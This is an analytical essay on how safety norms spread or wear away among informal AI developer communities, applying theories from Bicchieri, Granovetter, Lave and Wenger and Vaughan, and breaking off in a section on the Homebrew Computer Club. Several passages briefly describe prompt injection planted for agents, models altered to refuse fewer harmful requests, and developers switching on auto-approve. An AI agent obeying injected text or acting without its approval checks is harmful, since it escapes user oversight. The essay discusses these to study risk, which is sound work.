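# How informal engineering communities spread or erode safety norms in AI development

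## The communities, the norms and how a change in them can be seen

Informal engineering communities are groups of people who build or modify software together, or learn from one another, without a common employer or a binding safety policy. In AI development they include volunteer research groups, people who trade altered models on sharing sites, small startups and their circles of friends and former colleagues, and programmers who run AI agents on their own machines. These people share expectations about how a decent engineer behaves, including whether to publish code, whether to test a model before posting it, and how closely to watch a program that can delete files. These expectations can make the work safer or more dangerous, and they can change without anyone announcing it.

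These groups contribute substantially to AI development. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) credit grassroots organisations such as EleutherAI and LAION with open datasets and models, some of which matched or beat comparable models from closed laboratories when released. EleutherAI's test suite for language models has become a de facto industry standard, so even companies with their own safety teams can adopt choices made by volunteers.

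### Four people outside the frameworks

The maintainer of an open-source AI project looks after code that strangers depend on, such as a library for running language models. She decides which contributions to accept, what the default settings are and what the documentation warns about. But anyone who dislikes a decision can make a *fork*, a copy of the code that others develop outside her control. A safeguard that users hate may survive only in the version they have left. She is also short of time. Tan and colleagues argue that safety work such as red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults) needs steady investment, which volunteer groups cannot reliably provide.

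The hobbyist who modifies and reposts models starts from an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Most of what people loosely call open-source AI is of this kind, often released without the training data or the full recipe. He retrains the model over a weekend on a home graphics card and uploads the result to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The change may be harmless, such as improving the model's Finnish. It may also produce a *safety-modified model*, an open-weight model that third parties have altered so that it refuses fewer harmful requests. The next user should be able to learn which kind of change was made from the *model card*, the document that accompanies a model and states its purpose, limits and risks, but can't count on it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*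 (2026), a position paper that proposes a better template, assumes that documentation goes missing or out of date as models are repeatedly modified and reposted.

A five-person startup has little institutional structure around its engineers. Nobody has "safety" in their job title, review means asking whoever sits opposite, and the person who wrote a feature may well decide when it ships. Many programmers work in organisations about this small. Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, found in its annual survey that 16.8 per cent of respondents worked in organisations with fewer than 20 employees. Another 10.5 per cent worked alone, up from 3.9 per cent a year earlier.

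Another group is developers who run *AI agents* on their laptops. An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as running commands or sending email, to reach a goal. Many of these tools ask before taking a risky step, but after dozens of requests a developer may be tempted to turn on *auto-approve*, a setting that lets an agent act without asking permission each time. One danger is that the model makes a mistake. Another is *prompt injection*, which is text hidden in material an agent reads, such as a web page or bug report, that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of respondents who use coding assistants or agents use them every day. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) describes a May 2026 poll in which 44 per cent strongly agreed that security concerns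 were a barrier to adopting agents, compared with 56 per cent in the previous year's survey. The drop could mean that the tools got safer or that people got used to them.

The same person can of course be all four in one week.

### What formal governance is, and where it stops

Formal governance at the large laboratories consists of written safety frameworks, internal review, and somebody with the authority to approve or block a release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability, such as giving real help towards a biological weapon, at which the company must add protections. Nine set conditions for stopping a deployment, eight for halting development, and all twelve include some form of oversight.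 At OpenAI, for example, an internal group reviews and approves the company's accounts of how a model could cause severe harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most risk management as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to turn some practices into law.

A framework binds the company that wrote it, but maintainers and hobbyists never signed one. A company also loses control over a model with public weights once others download it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a developer that releases the weights cannot shut down what others build with them.

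The laws behind the frameworks mostly assign duties by developer size. California's Senate Bill 53 requires "large frontier developers" to publish a framework. The EU's AI Act also covers smaller developers, but it has gaps where these four people work. Since August 2025, anyone who releases a general-purpose model has had to document it, yet *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) notes that those who release free open-source models without systemic risk need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), someone who modifies an existing model becomes a "provider" with duties of their own only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation that went into the original training.

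For a model that needed 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, that line is one-third of the total, or about 3.3 × 10^23 operations. A good home graphics card running nonstop at, say, 10^14 operations a second would take a little over a hundred years to reach it.

The laptop developer does not train models. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the regimes that use computing thresholds and finds that they all attach their obligations to training rather than to inference, which is the running of a finished model. The startup engineer is the most likely of the four to have to deal with the Act, because a firm that builds an agent on someone else's model has to obtain the model's documentation and account for its known limitations in the firm's own risk management. But the duties for high-risk systems do not start until 2027 and 2028.

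Ordinary laws, such as those against breaking into computers, still apply to everyone. But they give little guidance on questions like whether to run one more test before uploading, and people mostly look to each other for that.

### Telling a norm from its neighbours

A *norm* is a pattern of conduct people follow because they believe their peers follow it and expect it of them. In *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014) distinguish empirical expectations (what I think others do) from normative expectations (what I think others believe one should do). They count a practice as a social norm only if people's willingness to follow it depends on both. "Others" here means particular people. In their running example, child marriage, a father looks to his own village and relatives and ignores what families do in distant countries. For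 a hobbyist, the people who matter are perhaps two hundred members of a chat server, and a safety researcher at a large laboratory may well not be one of them.

Suppose a hobbyist tests every model on a batch of harmful requests before posting it, to see which ones it refuses. She might have any of at least five reasons for doing this, and her conduct would look the same to an onlooker whichever it was.

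A developer who tests a model before posting it is following a norm if she tests because the people whose respect she wants do it and would think less of her for skipping it. She may have other reasons. If she fears a fine, she is obeying a law, an explicit rule that a state lays down and that stays in force when people ignore it. She may have accepted the terms of a licence, the permission that a model's owner grants to its users. A *behavioural-use licence*, for example, lets anyone use a model but forbids listed harmful uses. Like a law, it exists on paper whatever people do. If the test sits in a script that she wrote two years ago and no longer thinks about, it is a habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which does not depend on whether one expects the neighbours to do it. If she is convinced that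 posting an untested model is wrong, and would go on testing even if nobody else on the site did, she is acting on a strong private opinion.

If an engineer's friends stop testing their models, she will keep testing hers if she does it out of habit or conviction, but not if she was following a social norm. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) points out that "nobody else does it" is a reasonable excuse for breaking a social norm but not for breaking a moral rule. It also reports that people's personal beliefs about what is right often fail to correlate with what they do, whereas their beliefs about what their group thinks is right correlate fairly regularly. If that holds for engineers, an essay on the dangers of untested models could convince every hobbyist who reads it without changing what they do, as long as each of them still believes that the others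 don't test.

Real cases are less clear-cut than the five reasons suggest. A licence clause can become a norm once users start scolding one another for breaking it, and a norm that everybody has followed for years can turn into a habit.

A *safety norm* is a norm meant to prevent harm from a system, such as testing before release or limiting what an agent may do. Newcomers may pick up such norms, or carelessness, in a *community of practice*, a group that shares a craft and passes on its standards mainly through joint work. *Normalization of deviance* is the process by which breaking a safety rule comes to seem acceptable because nothing bad has followed so far. For example, someone might turn on auto-approve for one dull job, see nothing go wrong, and a month later have it on for everything. This is one person's bad habit until colleagues notice it and conclude that competent people work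 that way, at which point the norm has changed.

### Openness, risk and release

The norms that matter most here concern openness (what people should share), risk (what precautions a competent engineer takes) and release (when and how to publish).

Openness is the oldest of the three loyalties. Tan and colleagues describe the machine-learning community as having embraced open source "as both a cultural and technical norm", and researchers routinely release code and models with their papers. Participants in the discussions behind *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) stressed that openness alone does not guarantee responsibility, and it remained a point of tension whether a community can make openness depend on context and still keep to open-source norms. How a community handles risk depends largely on what its engineers consider competent work. They will take a precaution without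 enforcement if they regard it as part of the craft, but will probably skip it when it is inconvenient if they regard it as paperwork for lawyers.

Release is a separate question from openness, because nobody can take published weights back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) states that releasing open-weight models creates permanent and widely distributed access. Someone who fully supports sharing can therefore still want a *staged release*, which means publishing a system in steps so that people can look for harms before the next step. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* recommends that developers who plan to release their weights first offer the model through a controlled service, and release the weights only after a sufficient time without substantial harm. Security researchers have a similar compromise called *coordinated disclosure*, in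 which the person who finds a software flaw tells the software maker privately and publishes it after a fix or a deadline.

### Three signs of a norm

Changes in formal governance are easy to date. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023. Norms don't have version numbers, so an observer has to infer changes from what people do, what they think others expect, and what happens to those who break a norm.

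Conduct is the easiest sign of a norm to count, but it is also the easiest to misread, as the hobbyist's five reasons show. A norm can be strong even when few people visibly follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of the Ik, a starving people of hunter-gatherers, some of whom hunted alone so that nobody could call on them to share. Anyone counting acts of sharing would have found few and concluded that the norm was gone, yet people were going to great trouble to avoid it. A developer who posts a safety-modified model from a throwaway account might also be avoiding a norm they still recognize.

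People's expectations of each other can be wrong. In one survey that the same entry describes, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they guessed that only half of other landlords were. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. In principle, every engineer in a community could prefer slower releases while believing that the others would laugh at the idea.

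The third sign is informal sanctions, which include rewards such as praise, status and reputation, and punishments such as ridicule, shaming and ostracism. In software, they tend to leave a written trace, such as an angry thread, a rejected contribution or a fork. Their absence is harder to interpret. If nobody is criticized for posting untested models, everyone may be testing or nobody may care, and the only way to tell is to check the record of what members did.

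Stack Overflow's surveys show that developers' conduct can change without a matching change in belief. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of respondents who used AI tools rose from 62 per cent in 2024 to 79 per cent in 2025. Over the same year, the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43 to 33 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. Someone who had seen only the trust figures would have predicted falling use. Employers may have pushed developers to use the tools, or developers may have looked around and decided that this was how people worked now, which would be a norm in the making. We can't tell which from these figures, since neither question asks what respondents think their colleagues expect.

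These survey figures are also less precise than they look. Our World in Data cautions that the respondents are not a random sample, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey, and that the question about use changed in 2026. Stack Overflow reports that 87 per cent of respondents had some level of trust in AI output in 2026, up from about a third. This rise does not necessarily mean that respondents became less cautious, because 48 per cent chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", an answer that a thorough sceptic could also give. Only 6.6 per cent trusted the tools for many tasks including important work decisions.

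Each kind of evidence captures some of the signs and misses others. Theory provides no evidence of its own, but it helps an observer decide where to look. Histories of earlier computing groups can trace all three signs over decades, but only through the records people made and kept. Interviews and field studies are strongest on expectations, because a researcher can ask what a colleague would think. Case reports of disputed releases show sanctions in detail, but only in disputes that became public. Counts from model-sharing sites measure conduct at scale, including the share of downloads that goes to independent developers. Records of how developers supervise agents give more detail, such as whether somebody approved a command or turned off the approval prompt. Neither the counts nor these records show why people acted as they did.

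The remaining problem is to show which belief caused the conduct. Bicchieri and colleagues doubt that surveys can do this, because people may not answer truthfully or accurately, and even honest answers do not reveal the cause. An experiment can, by changing what participants believe about their peers and seeing whether they act differently, but the setting is usually very unlike anyone's real work. As a compromise, Bicchieri and colleagues favour vignettes, short invented situations in which the researcher varies what other people do and approve of. Goerges and Nosenzo, in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, assess three methods economists use to measure norms and find drawbacks in all of them.

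## Theories of how a norm spreads or wears away

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens a group's norms to the grammar of a language, which emerges from people's interactions without anyone planning it. A practice such as testing models before posting them can spread from one hobbyist to two hundred, and the same two hundred can drop it within a month. Four theories suggest how such changes happen. Newcomers may pick up a norm by working beside people who follow it. People may conform because of what they believe others do and expect of them. A practice may spread in a chain reaction, with each person who adopts it bringing in the next. And people may get used to a danger because it hasn't hurt them yet. The theorists were writing about photocopiers, riots and a space shuttle, so applying their ideas to AI developers takes some guesswork.

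### Learning at the edge of the group

*Situated Learning* (Lave and Wenger, 1991) describes how newcomers learn through "legitimate peripheral participation". Their participation is legitimate because the group accepts them, and peripheral because they start with small tasks. As they take on more, they move towards full membership. In an open-source AI project, a newcomer might correct a typo in the documentation, then fix a small bug, and a year later review other people's code. Along the way he sees which contributions the maintainer sends back, and whether she ever asks what a model refuses to do. By the time he reviews code himself, he has a fair idea of what a careful reviewer asks, although nobody has given him a rule. In the extracts on New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning*, Lave and Wenger stress that learning is more than receiving facts and involves the whole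 person. That would include a person's attitude to risk.

Brown and Duguid (1996) argue in *Stolen Knowledge* that instructors can put only a small part of any practice into words, and that learners have to take the rest by watching. Their example is the poet Rabindranath Tagore. A great musician staying in the house set out to teach him music, but Tagore learned nothing from the lessons. He "stole" what he did learn by listening while the man played for pleasure. Lave and Wenger, whom they quote, hold that such learning happens whether or not anyone means to teach. So a project can pass on careless habits as easily as careful ones. If the contributor guide calls for a safety test and the maintainer merges her own changes without one, newcomers will probably learn to skip it.

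The classic field study here is Julian Orr's work on photocopier repair. Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in California, took the company's technician training and then followed its repair teams in the 1980s. Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* retells his findings at length. The technicians visited customers alone but ate together whenever they could, and they swapped what Orr calls war stories. One story concerned a new circuit board in the 1075 copier. When a part called a dicorotron short-circuited, the machine shut down and displayed the error code E053. The manual's instructions for E053 listed components to replace, but not the dicorotron. Occasionally a second code, F066, also appeared, and its instructions did lead to the faulty part. The storyteller and a colleague had spent four hours chasing the fault, but anyone who had heard the story knew to check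 the dicorotrons.

The technicians had reasons for departing from the manual. The engineers who designed the machine wrote the manual without help from the people who repaired it. Xerox had intended the 1075 for fewer than 40,000 copies a month, but customers ran it at six or seven times that volume, and it failed in ways nobody had foreseen. The manual consisted largely of decision trees, which directed a technician to a part without explaining why, so he had nothing to reason from when the tree didn't cover a fault. John Seely Brown, who later directed the research centre, recalls that a technician who walked in carrying the manual "looked like a fool", which amounts to an informal sanction against following official procedure. But the technicians trusted the wiring diagrams, because these helped them trace cause and effect.

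A developer running agents on a laptop may treat a laboratory's safety checklist much as the technicians treated that manual. Brown and Duguid trace this kind of trouble to people imposing abstractions from one practice on another. People are presumably more likely to follow a rule if it comes from someone who does the same work and explains the reasons for it. In a later article, *Knowledge and Organization* (2001), Brown and Duguid add that people get their working identity more from their practice than from their employer. A chief executive and a technician at a large company probably each have more in common with their peers elsewhere than with each other. If that is right, safety norms should spread easily between programmers at different firms, and much less easily from a firm's lawyers to its programmers.

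Critics of this theory often complain that the word "community" makes these groups sound too harmonious. Brown and Duguid reply that Lave and Wenger never meant the word to imply harmony, and that such communities are often "diffuse, fragmented, and contentious". That is a fair defence, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction. When a project's members disagree, a newcomer can copy any of several practices, and the theory gives no way to predict which one.

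### What people believe the others do

Bicchieri's theory starts from beliefs, and it doesn't require people ever to have worked together. She sets out her exact conditions in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Take a rule R, such as "test a model on harmful requests before posting it", a type of situation S in which the rule applies, and a population P, such as the members of one chat server. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P consists of people who meet two conditions:

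1. *Contingency.* The person knows that R exists and applies to situations of type S.
2. *Conditional preference.* The person prefers to follow R in such situations, provided that (a) she believes that enough of P follows it, and either (b) she believes that enough of P expects her to follow it, or (b′) she believes that enough of P expects her to, prefers her to, and may punish or reward her.

The population *follows* the norm if enough of these people believe that (a) and either (b) or (b′) hold, and therefore prefer to comply. "Enough" has no fixed value. Each person has her own threshold, and her choice depends on whether she believes the others have reached it.

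A norm can therefore exist while nobody follows it. On a server where most members would test if they thought the rest did, but nobody thinks so, the norm is inactive. Credible news about what other members do might be enough to activate it.

Bicchieri also requires that people's interests partly conflict in S. Suppose two hobbyists run a shared collection of models. Testing takes a weekend, and both benefit from the collection's good reputation. With the numbers from her version of the prisoner's dilemma, each gets 3 if both test and 1 if neither does. If only one tests, she gets 0 and the other gets 4. Somebody who cares only about these numbers will skip the test, because skipping gets her 4 instead of 3 if the other tests and 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't. A norm follower likes it best when both test, next best when neither does, then when she alone skips, and least when she alone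 tests. She therefore prefers to do whatever the other does. Two norm followers can settle into both testing or both skipping, and a change in what they expect of each other is enough to move them from one to the other.

Testing happens on a home computer, where nobody sees it. Bicchieri suspects that norms about private conduct last longer than others because people cannot see the violations, but that they may collapse very quickly once people learn how common violations are. A campaigner who tries to shame uploaders by announcing that four in five skip the test could therefore destroy the norm.

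Most of us follow most norms by reflex, without consulting our beliefs about anyone, which is an obvious objection to Bicchieri's theory. She agrees about the reflex, but replies that beliefs and preferences are dispositions, which a person may notice only when something disappoints them. A man who tells the truth without thinking about it may discover, in a place where everybody lies, that he would rather lie too. This answers the objection but makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher has to wait for a disappointment or stage one.

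The conditions also describe what keeps a norm going but not how the expectations first arose. Bicchieri (2010) takes up this problem in *Norms, preferences, and conditional behavior*, in answer to critics. One plausible source is learning at the edge of a group, as when a newcomer watches a maintainer reject an untested model and finds out what people there do and what they will expect of him.

### Chain reactions

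Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, models how a group behaves when its members have different thresholds. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person does it. His main example is a riot, but the model applies to any yes-or-no decision whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others have made it.

Suppose each of 100 engineers on a server will publish a model's failed tests along with the model once a certain number of the others do. This number is the engineer's threshold, and it is 0 for one engineer, 1 for another, 2 for another, and so on up to 99. The engineer with threshold 0 publishes alone, which is enough for the engineer with threshold 1. Those two are enough for the engineer with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 publish. If the engineer with threshold 1 were slightly more cautious and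 had a threshold of 2 instead, adoption would stop at the first engineer, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two others to publish.

The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51, a change too small for any attitude survey to detect. Yet a visitor would describe the first group as conscientious and the second as careless, apart from one unusual member. Granovetter warns that collective outcomes are poor evidence about the dispositions of the people who produced them.

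If F(x) is the share of the group whose thresholds are at or below x, and r(t) is the share that has adopted the practice by step t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). Adoption stops when F(r) = r. In the original group, F(0) is 1 per cent, F(1 per cent) is 2 per cent, and so on up to 100 per cent. In the altered group, F(1 per cent) is still 1 per cent, so adoption stops there.

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, but other distributions can produce sudden jumps too. Granovetter also tried bell-shaped distributions with an average threshold of 25. As he increased the standard deviation to about 12.2, the final number of participants rose gradually to six. Just beyond that point, it jumped to nearly 100. Chance differences in who joins a group also matter. If groups of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, 37 per cent of them contain nobody with a threshold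 of 0. Another 14 per cent contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. About half of the groups therefore end up with one adopter or none, although they all come from the same population. Two model-sharing servers with opposite habits may likewise be similar in most other ways.

An engineer's friends can lead her to adopt a practice even when the share of the whole group that has adopted it is below her threshold. Suppose her threshold is 50 per cent, and 48 of the 100 people on her server have adopted the practice. Of those 100 people, 20 are her friends, and 15 of these friends have adopted it. If she gives a friend twice the weight of a stranger, she in effect counts 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and adopts it too.

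The same arithmetic applies when people give up a practice, because each person who stops publishing failures makes it easier for the next to stop. Damon Centola later tested a related idea, the tipping point, in laboratory groups. But a threshold describes only behaviour. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing cars was right or particularly want to do it. They joined in because they would have lost status by hanging back. Engineers could likewise copy a shortcut that most of them privately think is stupid.

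Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, object that people don't wait forever for an exact number of others to act. They simulated groups whose members randomly acted against their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time on average. In groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical point, only a quarter of the chain reactions reached nearly everyone when members followed their thresholds exactly. With the added randomness, the reactions converged on full participation within about 25 steps, and in groups of 1,000 they needed only about ten. In groups of ten, outcomes stayed almost as erratic as before. The single missing engineer therefore probably matters little on a site with a million users, where somebody will sooner or later publish failed tests on a whim, but she may decide the outcome at a five-person startup. Macy and Evtushenko still keep Granovetter's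 central point that what a group does need not match what its members want.

Another complaint is that nobody can measure thresholds with confidence before people act, so it is easy to explain any outcome afterwards. Granovetter proposes inferring thresholds from the order in which people adopted a practice in some places, then using them to predict what happens in others. David Dozier tried this with family planning in 23 Korean villages, using 18 to predict the other five. The method did far better than standard ones when the women's characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Even the good results need caution, because Dozier could not have measured some of those characteristics in advance. Still, the exercise shows that the threshold model can fail a test, and dated uploads from model-sharing sites would allow a similar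 one.

### Getting used to danger

All of this applies equally to harmless practices, such as engineers copying each other's choice of fonts. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan looks instead at what happens when people take a risk and nothing goes wrong.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The rubber O-rings that sealed hot gas inside the joints of its booster rockets had failed. NASA had known for years that gas was eroding them. Vaughan says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that engineers investigated the first time, thought they understood the cause, and then saw the next launches go well. When the damage recurred, a second ring behind the first held. NASA waived the requirements for the O-rings, accepting minimal erosion, and its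 staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers added heat-resistant putty as a further seal, and how each safe return seemed to confirm that the repair worked. Engineers warned about the cold before the last launch, but they lacked the data to persuade the managers.

Vaughan found the same cycle each time. A sign of danger appeared, NASA officially acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. A safe flight then became evidence for the next review.

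Vaughan's "normalization of deviance" describes staff who conformed to a standard that had moved. According to a summary of her book by Psych Safety, a site on safety at work, nobody broke the rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. Vaughan says in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that conduct outsiders see as "objectively deviant" can become normal to insiders. People often use the term to mean plain rule-breaking, which is nearly the opposite of what she found.

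NASA had a written requirement and kept records of its waivers, which Vaughan could trace, but a hobbyist who goes from running fifty test prompts on each model to twenty, and then to five, has only her memory of what she used to do. Someone who joins when the number is five will learn five as the standard, as Lave and Wenger describe. Some writers on AI agents now use Vaughan's term for developers who stop checking what their agents do.

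Before Vaughan's book, a common explanation of the Challenger disaster was groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress its doubts. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* recounts how social scientists found symptoms of it at NASA, including overconfidence and stereotypes about the outside firm whose engineers had objected. Vaughan argues that the trouble was organizational and had built up through years of routine decisions, so the psychology of one tense meeting cannot account for it. She sees a similar process behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia seventeen years later, in 2003. That recurrence supports her view, though groupthink could also recur. Which explanation is right matters in practice, because a brave dissenter can counter groupthink but may not help much if the dissenter's own standards have drifted along with everyone else's.

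Orr's technicians departed from official procedure too, and they seem to have been right. Much of the difference between the two cases lies in how soon people find out that they are wrong, so they learn a lot from practical experience about frequent failures but little about rare ones. A technician who misjudges a copier usually has a broken copier that afternoon. Engineers could misjudge the O-rings for years, because the joint nearly always held.

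### One accident in 500 sessions

The strongest objection to Vaughan's idea as a general account of carelessness is that getting used to things can be reasonable. If a precaution has prevented nothing in a hundred tries, it may be useless, and people who drop it may simply be learning. Some arithmetic helps to answer this objection.

Suppose that skipping a check, such as reading an agent's commands before it runs them, carries an independent 1 in 500 chance of an accident in each session. The chance that an engineer who skips it has no accidents in 100 sessions is (499/500)^100, or about 0.82. So about 82 per cent of these engineers can point to an accident-free record, but 1,000 of them would have about 200 accidents across their 100,000 sessions.

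A spotless record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the true risk were 1 in 5,000 per session instead of 1 in 500, the chance of 100 clean sessions would be 98 per cent, only 1.2 times as high. The record should therefore barely change anyone's opinion of the risk. An engineer would need about 1,500 clean sessions to reject a risk of 1 in 500 at the conventional 5 per cent level.

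She could learn the risk much faster by asking other engineers, provided that people with bad experiences are as talkative as people with good ones. Of the 1,000 engineers, about 819 have had no accident and 181 have had at least one. Suppose that one in five of those without an accident posts about how many hours the shortcut saves, while only one in twenty of the others admits what happened, because it is embarrassing to explain a mistake like wiping a customer's database. Readers then see about 164 posts praising the shortcut and 9 reporting an accident. About 5 per cent of the posters report an accident, when the true share among all engineers is 18 per cent. Someone who trusted the posts would estimate the risk at roughly 1 in 1,900 sessions, just over a quarter of the true risk. The posting rates are made up, but any gap in this direction makes the shortcut look safer than it is. The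 164 favourable posts also serve as examples for engineers who are waiting to see how many competent people take the shortcut.

Publicizing accidents could correct readers' impression of the risk. If the unlucky engineers posted at the same rate as the lucky ones, readers would see 36 accident reports beside the 164 cheerful posts, which is the true 18 per cent. But if half of the unlucky engineers posted, their reports would make up more than a third of the total, and readers would overestimate the danger. The best correction would be a public list of all 200 accidents together with the total of 100,000 sessions, so that readers could work out that the risk is 1 in 500 per session.

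The example understates the problem in two ways. First, real accidents may not be independent. An attacker who uses prompt injection can plant the same text where thousands of agents will read it, so a long period without accidents may end for everyone on the same day. Second, the person who takes the shortcut may not be the one who gets hurt. A hobbyist who posts an untested model may never hear about the harm it does to a stranger, so her record can stay clean however many accidents there are.

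### Groups that anyone can leave

Xerox and NASA could dismiss people, but the maintainer of an open-source project can do little more than reject a contribution or ban a contributor, who can respond by forking the code. Brown and Duguid describe a similar process among companies, called "fissioning", in which people who find their ideas blocked in one organization leave and form another. Their example is the engineers and ideas that passed from Bell Labs through Shockley and Fairchild to Intel. Copying a repository takes almost no money, unlike starting a chip company, and a maintainer who knows this may well soften a default before anyone threatens to leave.

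In Bicchieri's terms, easy exit undermines condition (b′), because people who conform only because others might punish them have little reason to continue once they can easily leave. Those who meet condition (b), who accept that others have a legitimate claim on them, may continue. But a norm exists relative to a population, and a fork creates a new one, where the old expectations may not hold for either group. Departures can also change the outcome in Granovetter's model. If the engineer with threshold 1 leaves for a fork, adoption among the 99 who remain stops at one person, just as it would if she had stayed and become more cautious.

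Forking also helps cautious people, since members who find a project reckless can start a stricter version of it. Whoever leaves can copy all the code, so their main loss is the people who review changes and answer questions. Orr observed that the technicians recognized no status except that of a competent practitioner, and that a technician could earn fame only by telling colleagues about the problems he had solved. They depended on each other's stories to do their jobs. Where AI developers depend on one another as much, a sarcastic remark from somebody they admire may restrain them more than a ban.

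The desire for a good reputation only helps if the group admires care. If the group prizes speed, or models that refuse nothing, that desire will make members less careful. It also has little effect on somebody who posts from a throwaway account and needs no help.

### Where the predictions differ

All four mechanisms can operate in one group, and any of them can be made to fit almost any story after the fact. But they lead to different expectations about what comes before a change in conduct and what should not happen.

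| Mechanism | What should come before the change | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by joining in (Lave and Wenger) | Newcomers work beside people with different habits, and take those habits along to their next project | Newcomers follow written rules that the experienced members ignore |
| Expectations (Bicchieri) | People revise their beliefs about what others do or demand, while their private opinions stay the same | People carry on as before after learning that hardly anyone else complies |
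| Thresholds (Granovetter) | A few early adopters become visible and others follow in sequence, with very different results in similar groups | Most people act the same way however many others have acted |
| Normalization of deviance (Vaughan) | People take a series of small shortcuts, each after a spell without accidents | Standards fall in a single jump, or fall right after a serious accident that everyone knows about |

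How quickly a norm changes is a useful clue to which theory applies. Vaughan's process should be gradual, whereas Bicchieri's collapse of expectations or Granovetter's chain reaction can be over in days. Interviews can then help to tell the last two apart, because Granovetter's model requires only that people react to how many others are doing something, while Bicchieri's conditions also require them to believe that others expect something of them.

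Publicity about an accident would test the theories more sharply. If a project publishes an account of an accident that followed a skipped check, Vaughan's theory predicts that members will become more careful, because a danger they had learned to discount has turned out to be real. But if the account also mentions that most members have been skipping the check for months, Bicchieri's theory predicts that some readers will become less careful, because they have learned that others don't comply. An experimenter could show one group an account of the accident alone, and another group the same account with the number of people who skip the check.

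Sometimes none of the four theories applies, because people are responding to the same event and hardly influence each other. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people on a street put up their umbrellas at the same moment because it has started to rain. Similarly, if a thousand developers turn on auto-approve in the same week, a researcher should first find out whether the vendor changed the default.

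## Hobbyist computer clubs and the norm of sharing

Orr's technicians swapped stories because one company paid them all to fix the same machines. Members of the Homebrew Computer Club, which met near Stanford University in California from 1975 to 1986, had no common employer, and few of the earliest members had a working computer. They still gave each other parts and programs, and spent whole evenings helping each other. Their newsletters show how they taught newcomers to share, and how they reacted when a software company asked them to stop copying its product.

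### How Homebrew taught people to share

Two hobbyists, Gordon French and Fred Moore, held the first meeting of the Homebrew Computer Club on 5 March 1975 in French's garage. In its first newsletter, the club counted 32 people, six of whom had a home-built system running (Homebrew Computer Club, 1975). As the meeting ended, a man named Marty held up a microprocessor chip, asked who could use it and gave it away. Moore, who edited the newsletter, wrote of a "spontaneous spirit of sharing".

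By early 1976, some 250 to 300 people were coming to the Homebrew Computer Club every other Wednesday in an auditorium at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, and the meetings had settled into a routine, described in the club's March 1976 newsletter. In the "mapping period", run by the engineer Lee Felsenstein, people announced what they needed or could offer. They then sought each other out in the "random access period". Noguchi (1976), in *Breaking 'bytes' and 'bits' together*, a report for the Palo Alto Times, mentions an offer of three spare Star Trek tapes, and a table at the front where members left tapes, manuals and program listings for anyone who needed them.

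In the Homebrew Computer Club's April 1975 newsletter, Moore also asked each newcomer to fill in a questionnaire, which he would take as a sign of active membership, and to put a dollar in the hat. He then printed the answers with names and telephone numbers, so everyone could see what each person owned, needed and could offer. Everyone had something to give, he wrote, "even if it is only time or energy". Liza Loop, who ran an educational computer centre and called herself "not primarily a computer person", needed a teletype and listed apples and fresh eggs among the things she had access to. In Bicchieri's terms, a newcomer could learn from the list what others did and from the form what they expected of her.

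In the Homebrew Computer Club's July 1975 newsletter, Moore also thanked about a dozen people by first name. One had supplied a text editor written by Intel, the chip maker. Another had made photographic negatives of circuit boards from MITS, the company behind the popular Altair kit computer, apparently so that members could make their own. Copying a manufacturer's design could earn a member public thanks. Members also showed off what they had built. In *It's a Hobby*, Moore (1975) urged them, "Bring your beast in for a demo!" and argued that people who shared their experience made cheap home computing possible for more of them.

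People remember Moore for urging members to "bring back more than you take". Nobody enforced this ideal, and it suited software much better than hardware, because a member could give away a program and still have it, while Marty had one chip fewer after his gift. The routines didn't suit everybody either. One member complained in July that the regulars talked as if everyone had been at all the meetings, and another asked for the basics, "very basic".

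### The copied tapes

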